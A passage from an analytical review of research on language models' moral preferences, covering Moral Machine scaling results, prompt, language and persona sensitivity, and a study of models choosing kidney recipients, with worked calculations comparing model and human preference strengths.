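with a standard error of 0.01 on the exponent. A model with ten times the parameters has 10^(−0.10), or 0.79, times the distance, a fall of about 21 percent. Halving the distance takes a thousandfold increase in size. The largest model in the study is nearly 4,000 times as big as the smallest, and the curve puts it at a little under half the distance.

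Model size accounts for half of the variation in the logarithm of the distance (R² = 0.50). In the regression that uses size alone, a typical model's distance differs from the predicted one by a factor of about 1.24, which is roughly the effect of a tenfold change in size. If these differences follow a bell curve, a model with a tenth of another's parameters will still be closer to human strength of preference about one time in four.

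Takemoto calls the relationship a scaling law and prefers a power law to three other curves. A straight line (R² of 0.16) and an exponential curve (0.19) fit much worse. A logarithmic curve, in which every tenfold increase in model size subtracts a fixed amount from the distance, reaches 0.47, only 0.03 below the power law. That gap is little reason to prefer the power law, because the logarithmic curve predicts the distance itself while the power law predicts its logarithm. The evidence that the distance falls as models get larger is stronger than the evidence for a power law. The decline persisted when Takemoto allowed for differences between model families, and it appeared in each of the four named families he analysed separately, though some of them had as few as eight models.

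### Extended reasoning and release date

Model configurations with extended reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, were closer to people, and the gain was greater in small models. In Takemoto's full regression, the distance from people is about 30 percent shorter for a reasoning model with one billion parameters than for a standard model of the same size. The advantage shrinks to 20 percent at ten billion parameters and 9 percent at 100 billion, and it disappears at around 550 billion. A tenfold increase in size shortens the distance by about 14 percent for reasoning models, compared with 24 percent for standard models.

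OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, fits this pattern in the 52-model study. Its preferences were much the same as GPT-4o's and about as far from those of humans.

The evidence for reasoning is weaker than the evidence for size. The interaction between the two has a p-value of 0.024, and two standard criteria for comparing regressions give different results. The full regression does clearly better on AIC, but the regression with size alone does very slightly better on BIC, which penalises each added term more heavily. Using fewer dilemmas for the reasoning models probably did not create the effect, since a smaller sample makes the AMCEs noisier and would tend to increase the distance slightly. But Takemoto's suggestion that extended reasoning "may be strictly necessary" where safety is critical and computing power is scarce goes well beyond what these results support.

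Release date added no significant explanatory power once the regression included size (p = 0.76). In the full regression, distance grows by an estimated 8 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from about a 3 percent decrease to a 20 percent increase. That interval is narrow enough to suggest that better training methods brought little yearly progress in the period covered. Takemoto notes that this period is short, since 95 percent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025.

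### What a distance of 0.8 or 1.2 means

Takemoto acknowledges that nobody has established what a shorter distance means for the quality of moral judgement in practice. For scale, a model's distance can be compared with the distances that some simple ways of answering would produce. None of the Moral Machine studies of language models reports these reference points, but they can be calculated from the human AMCEs.

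One is the coin-flipper, whose distance is 1.07. At the other extreme is a responder who always takes the majority side on the six primary attributes and ignores the other three. It spares every human over every pet, every younger group over every older one, every woman over every man, and so on. Its six primary AMCEs are all 1. The other three are 0, because Awad and colleagues randomised them in every type of dilemma. The squared distance is then

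(1 − 0.58)² + (1 − 0.51)² + (1 − 0.49)² + (1 − 0.35)² + (1 − 0.16)² + (1 − 0.12)² + 0.35² + 0.10² + 0.06² = 2.72,

and the distance is 1.65. The responder who sides with most people on every primary attribute is much further from them than a coin is. More than half of the squared distance comes from fitness and gender, where people are almost evenly split and the responder does not split at all.

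Some responders fall between these extremes, usually but not always taking the majority side on the primary attributes. Awad and colleagues also mention users who might follow a simple rule such as "let the car always go onward", which gives an AMCE of 1 for intervention and 0 for everything else. The table lists these responders' distances beside those from the 52-model study. Its ranges cover the two human values in use for number, 0.51 and 0.7.

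| Way of answering | Distance from humans | Models near this distance |
|---|---|---|
| Majority side 70% of the time | 0.57–0.64 | GPT-4 of January 2024 (0.6) |
| Majority side 80% of the time | 0.80 | Llama with 70 billion parameters (0.7–0.8) |
| Coin flip | 1.07–1.17 | Gemma with 27 billion parameters (1.1) |
| Majority side 90% of the time | 1.17–1.20 | Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet (1.2) |
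| Always staying on course | 1.42–1.50 | Llama 3.2 3B (1.5) |
| Majority side every time | 1.60–1.65 | Llama 3.1 8B (1.6) |

Models in the last column do not necessarily behave like the responder in their row. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, favours the smaller group, so it cannot always be taking the majority side. The distance also includes effects unrelated to morals, such as those of the option labels, which Oh and Demberg found could change the answers.

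The responder in the first row applies the same 70 to 30 lean to all six primary attributes and ignores the signal and who is in the car, yet it does about as well as the best of the 52 models. It scores well because its lean is mild, even though it weights species and gender equally and people care far more about species.

Takemoto's regression on size alone gives a typical distance from human preferences of 1.39 at one billion parameters, 1.11 at ten billion, 0.89 at 100 billion and 0.71 at a trillion. The predicted distance falls below that of a responder choosing at random somewhere between 6 and 16 billion parameters, depending on the human value used for number. Much of the improvement in the study therefore occurs among models that are further from people than random choice is. If the trend continued beyond the data, a model would need three to ten trillion parameters to match the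 responder with the uniform 70 to 30 lean.

### Where GPT-4's distance comes from

In Takemoto's first test, GPT-4 was among the models closest to people, although its preferences were often stronger than theirs. Splitting its squared distance from people by attribute shows how both can be true. A gap is excess strength if the model prefers the same side as people but more strongly, a shortfall if it prefers that side less strongly, and a wrong direction if it prefers the other side.

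Published values for GPT-4, rounded to one decimal place, cover six of the nine attributes.

| Attribute | Squared gap | Share of the total | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation to the vehicle | 0.160 | 26% | Excess strength |
| Number | 0.152 | 24% | Excess strength |
| Species | 0.102 | 16% | Excess strength |
| Gender | 0.078 | 13% | Excess strength |
| Fitness | 0.068 | 11% | Wrong direction |
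| Law | 0.063 | 10% | Excess strength |

Excess strength makes up 89 percent of the total, or 87 percent if the human value for number is 0.7. None of the six shows a shortfall. The choice between pedestrians and passengers, on which people barely have a preference, contributes the most.

Age, social status and intervention are missing, but they cannot change the result much. No version of GPT-4 had a distance above 0.8, so even allowing for rounding, these three attributes can add only about 0.1 to the sum. Excess strength would still account for roughly three quarters of it.

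GPT-4o's split is less lopsided. Over the seven attributes with published values, 77 percent of its squared distance comes from excess strength, 13 percent from shortfall (nearly all on age) and 10 percent from preferences in the wrong direction.

GPT-4 could come much closer to human strength of preference through moderation alone. Suppose it answered 53 percent of the dilemmas as it does now and flipped a coin for the rest. Because the coin favours neither side, every AMCE would shrink to 53 percent of its present value, and the distance over the six attributes would drop from 0.79 to 0.31. If each tenfold increase in model size reduces the distance by 21 percent, size would have to grow more than ten-thousandfold to achieve the same reduction.

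GPT-4 already ranks most of these considerations roughly as people do, and differs from people mainly by acting on them too consistently. Deciding some of its answers by coin flip could therefore shorten its distance from human preferences without making it any better at weighing lives. A shorter distance can come from better judgement, milder judgement or noise, and the score alone does not distinguish them.

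### Better direction or milder strength

The regressions in Takemoto's 2026 paper all use the total distance, so they show that large models and reasoning models are closer to people but not which part of the distance shrinks. The paper does not split the distance as above, but that split could be extended to all 75 configurations, because the nine AMCEs for each are in a supplementary table in Takemoto's online repository.

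If increasing a model's size mainly corrects the direction of its preferences, its AMCEs for species and number should rise from negative or near-zero values and may well pass the human values. If increasing size mainly moderates the strength of those preferences, AMCEs that start above the human values should fall towards them.

The 52-model study offers some evidence for the first explanation among the smallest models. The one- and three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models leaned towards saving pets, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama models nearly matched people on species. This change in species preference accounts for about half of the difference in squared distance between the one-billion and 70-billion models, and a little over a quarter of that between the three-billion and 70-billion models. The pattern is similar for gender, with the smaller Llama models favouring men and the larger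 ones favouring women. The two smaller Gemma 2 models favoured the smaller group, while the largest did not.

Some of this difference probably arises because small models misread who dies, as PaLM 2 may have done. A larger model that follows the text will look more human even if its values are the same. Misreading could also explain why extended reasoning helps small models more, since writing out the steps gives a model a chance to work out who dies. The study does not test this, though, and reasoning might equally well soften small models' preferences.

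The evidence that large models have more moderate preferences is mixed. The 70-billion-parameter Llama models come close to people on species and law, but these two attributes account for only about 5 percent of the models' squared distance from human preferences. The rest must come from attributes for which the paper gives no exact figures for these models. Most of the large commercial models still have much stronger preferences than people on species, and several still reverse the human preference on fitness.

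A model can be closer to human preferences overall and still exaggerate one of them more. OpenAI's o1-mini was closer overall than GPT-4o, and it matched the human AMCE of 0.1 on pedestrians versus passengers. But it spared the larger group almost without exception, the most extreme preference for number reported for any of the 52 models.

### Agreement between models and spread within one

Takemoto also observes that the distances of larger models lie closer together than those of smaller ones, and interprets this as more reliable moral judgement. The observation is based on inspecting the plot, without a statistical test. Takemoto suggests that larger models may be converging on a shared moral profile that reflects their training data, or that each may have become more consistent in its own way.

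Two models can be about equally far from human preferences and still disagree with each other. If each is 0.8 away from people, they can be up to 1.6 away from each other, depending on how each differs from people. GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama models are nearly the same distance from people, but GPT-4 spares humans over pets in more than 95 percent of decisions, while the Llama models do so in 75 to 80 percent.

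Variation between models is also different from spread within one model's answers, and a model at a distance of 0 from humans could still have no spread at all. For example, a model could give the same answer every time it sees a given dilemma, but spare the pets in a particular 21 percent of species dilemmas, perhaps because of the signal or the number of victims. Its AMCE for species would be 0.58, exactly the human value. If larger models follow their own rules more consistently, as Takemoto's second explanation suggests, their answers to a repeated dilemma may vary even less than those of small models. The scaling study cannot show whether this is so, because each model saw each dilemma only once.

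In a June 2026 audit, Ng and Kasneci measured how often four models repeated their choice of whom a robot should help in care, teaching and hotel settings. They tested 576 combinations of model, country and language, dilemma type, setting and prompt style. In 52.4 percent of these, the model chose the same option every time. The option that Moral Machine respondents favoured always came first, so a bias toward the first option may explain part of this uniformity.

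They scored this separately from whether a model followed the differences in preference strength between countries. In about a quarter of the combinations, the model leaned to the majority side and ranked the countries roughly correctly by strength of preference. But in two thirds of those cases, at least 95 percent of its answers went the same way. A model can therefore reflect differences in how strongly people in different countries feel while showing almost none of the disagreement among them. Extended reasoning did not guarantee more varied answers. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, was unanimous in 60.4 percent of its combinations, compared with 63.9 percent for GPT-4o and 32.6 percent for Mistral Large.

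## How far the result depends on wording, language and assigned persona

The possible first-option bias in Ng and Kasneci's audit raises a doubt about the strength of every measured preference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models' preferences on Moral Machine dilemmas as exaggerated and almost deterministic. It adds that their judgments shift with the prompt's language, its framing and any assigned persona (a description of someone the model should answer as). If both findings hold, an AMCE of 0.9 may describe a model's response to one particular question rather than a preference it shows however the question is worded.

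### A model that always answers "Case 1"

Suppose a model answers "Case 1" to every dilemma, whatever Case 1 contains. Repeating one dilemma 100 times would produce 100 identical answers. But across 100 age dilemmas, in 50 of which Case 1 spares the young, the model would spare the young 50 times. Its AMCE for age would be 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, the same value expected from a model that chooses at random, even though its choice of label never varies.

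This only works if the dilemmas are balanced, and Takemoto's were not. Oh and Demberg counted how often each label, Case 1 or Case 2, went with each side of an attribute and found a ratio of about three to one on all six primary attributes. Choosing Case 1 mostly meant sparing the larger group, pets, the old, people of higher status, the fit and men. A model that always answered "Case 2" on these dilemmas would have an AMCE of 0.51 for humans over pets and 0.51 for the young over the old. The AMCEs for human respondents are 0.58 and 0.49, so the model would look close to human on both.

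Oh and Demberg generated a balanced set of dilemmas and ran it on eight models. One version of the open model OLMo answered "Case 2" 99 percent of the time and another 96 percent, and both had AMCEs near zero on many attributes. GPT-4 had a much weaker preference for Case 2, choosing it 59 percent of the time and Case 1 33 percent of the time. The rest of its answers were invalid.

On the unbalanced dilemmas, a lean toward Case 2 as strong as GPT-4's would move the AMCE by about 0.14 on an attribute where the model had no preference. That could account for GPT-4's AMCE of −0.1 for fitness, since Case 2 mostly spared the less fit, and for up to a third of its 0.4 for women. It cannot produce an AMCE above 0.9. For number, the lean worked against GPT-4's preference for the larger group, so the label cannot explain that result.

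### Sixteen versions of one prompt

Oh and Demberg also rewrote the prompt in ways that should not change the answer. They swapped the labels, swapped the order of the two descriptions, put bars or hash signs between the parts, and turned the last instruction into a question. In another version they asked which case was better "for you" instead of for autonomous driving, which arguably does change the question, and in another they told the model never to start its response with "I", to discourage refusals. They tested 16 versions in total, using the original and all seven changes with the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" and again with "(A)" and "(B)".

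| Model | Answers changed, "Case" labels | Answers changed, "(A)/(B)" labels | Same answer in all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48% | 58% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 41% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 42% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16% | 25% | 12.6% |

The middle columns average over the prompt changes and compare each answer with the one to the original prompt. Choosing at random between two options would change the answer half of the time, so the smallest Llama was no more consistent than chance. Some of the other changes in answers may come from random sampling rather than wording, since the models ran at a temperature of 0.6. Oh and Demberg do not report how often an answer changed when the prompt stayed the same.

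The effect of rewording varied widely by attribute. For dilemmas about a single primary attribute, Oh and Demberg compared three answers: one to the original prompt and one to the rewritten prompt under each of two kinds of label. They counted a dilemma as flipped unless all three answers agreed, so random choices would flip 75 percent of dilemmas. Llama 3.1 70B flipped on 70 percent of gender dilemmas, 59 percent of those about age or fitness, and 45 percent of those about status, but only 22 percent of those about number and 16 percent of those about species. Excluding one unusual format, which listed the second label before the first, lowers the last two figures to 14 and 10 percent.

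Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld". That seems right for small models but too strong for the largest one, which chose the same side on species and number in most wordings. A high flip rate on gender is also not necessarily a fault. People in the Moral Machine spare women by 56 to 44, so two people picked at random would disagree on about half of the gender dilemmas. The larger gap in this evidence is that the rewording test did not include GPT-4, the clearest case of exaggeration.

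### One model in three wordings

Two multilingual studies tested Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, which the 52-model study also tested, and they got very different preferences from it.

In *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024) used the Moral Machine's own code and translations to generate 6,500 dilemmas in ten languages. Their prompt casts the model as a self-driving car that must choose one of two scenarios, and deliberately gives no hint of what would make a choice good. They measured the strength of preferences by averaging the absolute values of the nine AMCEs. No model had stronger preferences on average than people, who scored 0.27. Llama 3 70B scored 0.26, Gemini 1.0 Pro 0.15, GPT-3.5 0.10, and the other four usable models between 0 and 0.06.

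Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) simplified the dilemmas in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*. Each of their 460 questions names two groups, such as a boy and an elderly man, with no signals or passengers. The prompt ends with "it should save", so the model has to name a group instead of a label. They translated the questions into 107 languages and tested 19 models at temperature zero.

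| Source of the answers | What the prompt asks for | Humans over pets | Larger group | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the Moral Machine | Whom the car should spare | 79% | 75.5% | 56% |
| bin Ahmad and Takemoto, Llama 70B models | The better case for autonomous driving | 75–80% | not given | not given |
| Jin and colleagues, Llama 3 70B | Whom the car should save | 94% | 83% | 91% |
| Vida and colleagues, Llama 3 70B | One of two scenarios | below 50% | below 50% | slightly below 50% |

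Depending on the wording, the model matches the human preference on species, exaggerates it or reverses it. Vida and colleagues suspect that Takemoto's phrase about the better case nudges models towards approved answers. Another possibility, which nobody has tested, is that some models misunderstand the choice. A Moral Machine scenario describes who will die, so a model that picks the description of the group it would save has chosen that group's death. Llama 3 70B favoured pets, smaller groups, people of lower status and passengers, the reverse of the human preference on all four attributes. A single misunderstanding would explain this more simply than four unusual preferences.

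Naming a group also removes most of the order effect. When Jin and colleagues swapped the two groups, Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer 95 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent when Oh and Demberg swapped labelled descriptions. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 96 and 48 percent. The inconsistency with labels therefore comes largely from the format. GPT-4o Mini was the most consistent model under swapping, at 99.5 percent. It also chose humans over animals every time, and Jin and colleagues single it out for such all-or-nothing preferences.

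The bare questions make it harder to compare the models with people, though. Jin and colleagues took their human values from the Moral Machine, but their questions are closer to Bigman and Gray's. Bigman and Gray found that 87.7 percent of people forced to choose saved women, so Llama 3 70B's 91 percent barely exaggerates the human preference. Its 83 percent for saving the larger group is well below the 99.6 percent that Bigman and Gray found.

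Jin and colleagues summarise each model by its distance from people on six attributes, measured in shares rather than AMCEs. Llama 3.1 70B was closest at 0.55, GPT-4 scored 0.81 and GPT-4o Mini was furthest at 1.45. Measured against the worldwide human shares, a model that chose at random would score about 0.50, slightly better than Llama. A model that always took the majority side on all six attributes would score about 0.80, so exaggeration alone cannot explain GPT-4o Mini's score. Reversed preferences must contribute, or perhaps refusals, which Jin and colleagues found common in newer models on topics such as gender.

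### Changing the language

Jin and colleagues credit Llama 3.1 70B with capturing the nuances of human judgment, and on average it chose humans over pets 87 percent of the time. The breakdown by language suggests that this moderate average combines languages where the model was totally certain with languages where it had almost no preference. Jin and colleagues sorted the 107 languages into four clusters with similar answers, and in three of them the model always chose the humans. The fourth has 24 languages, among them Georgian, Filipino and Dutch. If the overall average gives every language equal weight, the model must have chosen humans only about 43 percent of the time in that cluster.

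The strength of a model's preferences changes with language, and sometimes their direction may too. Across all 19 models, the standard deviation between languages ranged from 15 to 25 points. The gap between a model's preferences and people's was unrelated to how many people speak the language. Poor translation could be part of the reason for the variation, since many of the 24 languages have little text online, but paid crowd workers rated the Filipino and Dutch translations highly.

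Vida and colleagues found that the direction of preferences was more stable across languages. Llama 3 70B kept its four reversed preferences in Western, Eastern and Southern languages, and Gemini preferred humans and lawful pedestrians in all three groups. The strength of preferences varied more. GPT-3.5 strongly favoured lawful pedestrians in Spanish, the only Southern language in the study, and its preference for smaller groups was weaker in the Eastern languages. Changing the language did not reliably bring out its speakers' preferences in either study.

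### Assigning a persona

Assigning a model different personas is another way to get varied answers from it. In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) wrote 14 personas in seven opposed pairs, such as old and young or conservative and progressive. They gave each persona 10,000 dilemmas like Takemoto's and compared its answers with those of matching people in the Moral Machine data.

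Without a persona, GPT-4o's distance from humans was 0.85. Six personas reduced it, to as low as 0.71 for an older person, and the other eight increased it, to as high as 1.16 for a progressive. GPT-3.5 came closer to humans with 13 of the 14 personas. Since old and young personas both helped, as did men and women, the improvement probably depends little on which person is described. Llama 2's results are of little use because it gave a valid answer only 6 percent of the time as a very religious person and 7 percent as a conservative.

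Of the assigned personas, the political ones changed GPT-4o's answers most. The conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart on the nine AMCEs, mainly because the conservative one favoured people of higher social status and the progressive one favoured those of lower status. Among real participants, conservatives and progressives gave nearly the same answers.

Kim and colleagues did not repeat dilemmas within a persona, so they cannot say whether a persona widens the spread of answers to one question. They show only that the model moves from one position to another. Mixing the two political personas would pull the AMCE for status towards zero because of a partisan split that the human data do not contain. The result might look moderate, but it would still lack the disagreement that exists within each human group.

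### Rewording that should change the answer

All of these tests check whether a model's answers change when they should stay nearly the same. A model can also fail by giving nearly the same answer when the meaning of a scenario has changed. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 short moral scenarios on which models were known to match people. They changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, so that the meaning changed a lot. For example, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". They had 374 Americans rate either the old or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and asked four models for the same ratings.

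The correlation between human and model ratings was 0.97 or higher on the original scenarios but between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones. Rewording moved people's ratings by 2.2 points on average, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o Mini and 1.25 for Centaur, a model trained on ten million human responses from psychology experiments. In the beard scenario, the mean human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o Mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82.

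The published ratings also show exaggeration. The correlation doesn't measure this, because doubling every rating would leave it unchanged, so a model can reach 0.99 and still be far too extreme. On the original scenarios, people's mean ratings were on average 2.9 points from neutral and GPT-4o Mini's were 3.8, and the model was more extreme on 29 of the 30. On the reworded scenarios, people's average fell to 1.1 points and they disagreed more among themselves. GPT-4o Mini's fell only to 3.5, so its exaggeration grew from 0.9 points on the familiar material to 2.4 on the unfamiliar material.

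A preregistered study cited in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) also found an almost perfect correlation between the model's ratings and the human means, although the two differed on most scenarios. In that study, however, the model used a much narrower range of the scale than people did. A high correlation can therefore occur whether a model's ratings are more or less extreme than people's.

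Models do respond to some changes in meaning. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models, including newer ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. In one, the only way to free some hostages is to kill a gang leader. The study then added a reason to break the rule by spelling out the benefit, describing the suffering vividly, or turning strangers into family. Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Among 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas, the shifts were 8 points for benefits, 11 for suffering and 12 for family.

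Added context shifted models and people by similar amounts on average, but most models responded most to benefits, while people responded most to family ties. Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not reliably shift on the same dilemmas as people did. The context also did not make decisive models undecided. The shift was about as large wherever a model started, so a model that broke the rule 10 percent of the time without the context might break it 20 percent of the time with it, which is still a strong preference for keeping the rule. Newer models tended to keep the rule more often before the context was added.

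Sauter and Schirmer averaged over three forms of the question and both orders of the answers, which keeps a label bias from being mistaken for a moral preference. But averaging would also make a model look evenly divided if it always broke the rule in one form of the question and never in another.

### Certain answers to a changing question

Models do sometimes combine certainty with inconsistency. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. To measure spread, they ran 200 of the posts through each model 15 times and scored the verdicts from 0 (all the same) to 1 (evenly divided among the five possible verdicts). GPT-4.1 averaged 0.04 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.06. A post with one differing verdict out of 15 would score 0.15, so both models must have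 given the same verdict every time on most posts. The temperature of 0.4 will have contributed to this agreement.

Small edits, such as adding an irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5 percent of verdicts, no more than the models' ordinary variation between runs. Retelling the post from another point of view changed 24 percent. Changing the instructions had a larger effect. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied where the instructions appeared and whether the model gave its verdict or its explanation first, agreement between versions was only 68 percent. Their sample for this test had a higher share of contested cases than the forum does, and they did not have people judge the reworded posts, so it is unclear how much steadier people would be.

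The lack of spread is therefore the most persistent part of the exaggeration when the question changes, at least in the larger commercial models. A new wording may change the answer, but the model repeats the new answer almost as uniformly. Large models also still favor humans and larger groups, provided that the prompt makes clear whom an answer saves. How far these preferences exceed people's depends on the wording, since Llama 3 70B can match people on species in one wording and spare humans 94 percent of the time in another. On gender, age, fitness and status, a single prompt is not enough to establish even the direction of the preference, and an AMCE for one of these attributes is weak evidence about the model unless it comes from balanced labels and several wordings.

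## Choosing who gets a kidney

Most Moral Machine tests give a model each dilemma only once, but a study of organ allocation repeated its questions dozens of times, which shows how much the answers vary. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) had nine models choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They released a first version in 2025 and presented the work in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

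The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models have since replaced all of them. They ran at the default temperature of 1, which leaves a model's probabilities for the next word unchanged. A model that gives one answer an 80 percent probability should therefore choose it in about 80 percent of repeated runs.

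### The human answers

The human answers come from three earlier projects. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when people may flip a coin instead of choosing. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) wanted a ranking of patients that an allocation program could use to break ties. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same questions over two weeks to see whether they changed their minds.

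| Source of the human answers | People | Questions | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| McElfresh and colleagues, first survey | 60 who had to choose, 62 who could flip a coin | 15 pairs of patients, of which the kidney study used 14 | 60 |
| Freedman and colleagues | 289 | All 28 pairs of eight patient profiles | 30 |
| Boerstler and colleagues | 19 and 52 in two studies | Six pairs per study, repeated over up to ten sessions | 30 |
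| McElfresh and colleagues, second survey | 132 who had to choose, 132 who could flip a coin | 40 random pairs per person | Used for training |

All the participants were paid and took part online. They had no specified medical training, according to *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State news article (Fetzer, 2026). Their answers show what lay people prefer in simplified cases, but real allocation also depends on medical compatibility and waiting-list rules.

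### Fourteen pairs of patients

The patients in the 14 pairs differ in age, drinks per day before diagnosis and number of dependent children. In nine pairs they differ on only one of these, for example an 18-year-old and a 32-year-old who both have no children and don't drink, and in the other five they differ on two or three. Each model answered the pairs in the same order as the people had, in one conversation, with its earlier answers still in the context. Each model had 60 such conversations, which produced 840 answers.

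Among people, 17.31 percent of answers went to the patient the minority chose. Among models, the share ranged from 0.24 percent for Llama 3.3 (two of 840 answers) to 6.19 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to an appendix, the model chose the same patient all 60 times in 101 of the 126 combinations of model and question. Even on the question where people agreed most, three of the 60 who had to choose picked the other patient.

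These percentages show exaggeration only if the majority in question is the human one, and for the models it isn't. The 6.19 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku can be reproduced from the appendix by counting, on each question, how often the model departed from its own most common answer. The same count reproduces the published figure for seven of the eight models in the comparison. The exception is GPT-4o, with 2.98 percent in the comparison but only one minority answer in 840, or 0.1 percent, in the appendix. (Gemini 1.5 Pro is missing from the comparison. Its appendix figures give 6 to 7 percent, slightly more than Claude.)

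When two patients differed only in the number of dependents, most people chose the one with more, while Claude mostly chose the one with fewer. Overall, at least 19 percent of Claude's answers went against the human majority, about the same rate as for people's own answers. But almost all of Claude's disagreement came from a few questions on which it consistently sided with the minority.

Comparing the 17.31 percent with the 0.24 to 6.19 percent therefore shows only a difference in spread. On age and drinking, nearly all models chose the younger patient and the lighter drinker, as people did, so the small spread does amount to exaggeration. In some of the mixed pairs, however, models consistently gave opposite answers. Offered a 32-year-old with two children and an 18-year-old with none, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the parent in 97 percent of runs, while GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 chose the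 18-year-old every time.

Dickerson and colleagues varied the procedure to test whether the results were robust. Removing the conversation history changed Claude's preferred patient on five of the 14 pairs, and so did describing Patient B first. Neither variation changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferred patient on any pair. Nearly all the changes involved dependents, so the direction of the models' preference is uncertain for that attribute but not for age or drinking.

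The researchers also tried temperatures of 0 and 2, and report that most models reversed their choice on the same two questions. For example, GPT-4o chose Patient A on one of them in every run at temperature 1, but Patient B in every run at 0 and 2. Temperature is an unlikely cause, because lowering it makes a model's most likely answer even more likely. If the two questions were swapped in the extra runs, the results for seven of the nine models agree almost perfectly across temperatures. A mix-up in the order seems the better explanation, and it would mean that even a temperature of 2 hardly made the answers more varied.

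### Ranking eight patients

Freedman and colleagues built eight patient profiles from three attributes with two values each. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Each respondent judged all 28 pairs. A profile's win-rate is the share of its seven pairs in which a respondent chose it, averaged over respondents.

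People and models all ranked the young, healthy patient who rarely drank first and the old, heavy-drinking patient with cancer last. People chose the top-ranked patient in 94 percent of that patient's matchups, and models did so in 95 to 100 percent. The rankings differ in the middle, where the choice is between younger patients who drink more and older patients who drink less.

The win-rates can also be used to calculate how often patients with a given attribute beat patients without it. The four young profiles meet one another in six contests, which a young patient always wins. Any further wins for the young must come from the 16 contests between a young and an old patient. The table applies this calculation to age and drinking.

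| Respondent | Chose the younger | Chose the rare drinker |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% | 78% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73% | 93% |

DeepSeek V3 comes close to what economists call lexicographic choice, in which a second factor matters only when the options tie on the first. A lexicographic chooser who puts age first always gives the kidney to the younger patient and considers drinking only when the ages match. That chooser would score 100 percent in the first column and 75 percent in the second. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash are close to the reverse pattern, with drinking first.

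DeepSeek V3 and people both score 78 percent on drinking, but the model uses drinking mainly to break ties on age, while people weigh it throughout. An average over many pairs can hide this difference, as it can in the Moral Machine.

The rules part company in the four pairs that set a young heavy drinker against an old rare drinker. Freedman and colleagues fitted a score to each profile with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for paired contests, in which the chance that profile i beats profile j is pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Their scores give these estimates for people:

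| Health of the young heavy drinker | Health of the old rare drinker | People choosing the younger |
|---|---|---|
| No other problem | Cancer in remission | 81% |
| No other problem | No other problem | 60% |
| Cancer in remission | Cancer in remission | 60% |
| Cancer in remission | No other problem | 34% |

When two patients are equally healthy, people favor the younger one over the one who drinks less, but only by 60 to 40, and a difference in health can reverse that preference. Someone who always put age first would score 100 percent in every row, and someone who always put drinking first would score 0. DeepSeek V3 chose the younger patient at least about 85 percent of the time across these four pairs, making a mild human preference close to a rule. Llama 3.3 instead follows the minority view as a rule, favoring the patient who drinks less.

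Hosseini, who led the study, told Fetzer that chatbots "fixate on a single factor, like drinking habits". That describes the two DeepSeek models, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the two Gemini Pro models rank the eight profiles in the same order as people do, and Claude, GPT-4o and Gemma 3 also mix the attributes to some extent. A model's dominant factor can also depend on whether the prompt includes the conversation history. Without it, GPT-4o and Claude put age strictly first instead of leaning towards drinking, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose whoever was labelled Patient A when the choice was between a young heavy drinker and an old rare drinker in the same state of health.

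For some uses, the strength of these preferences makes little difference. Freedman and colleagues simulated a kidney exchange that used their human scores only to break ties between solutions that saved the same number of patients. The scores ranged from 1 down to 0.003. When the researchers kept the order but narrowed the range to between 1 and 0.993, the program matched nearly the same kinds of patients. Exaggerating a preference would therefore do no harm there as long as the order stayed right. But a model that treated drinking as more important than age would change who received a kidney.

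### Cases that divide people

Boerstler and colleagues designed some pairs of patients to be an easy choice and others to divide people. In the easy pairs, one patient was better on most counts. Over 99 percent of human answers agreed on these, and the models almost always chose the same patient as people did. In the second of their two studies, three pairs divided people, with splits of 63 to 37, 53 to 47 and 72 to 28.

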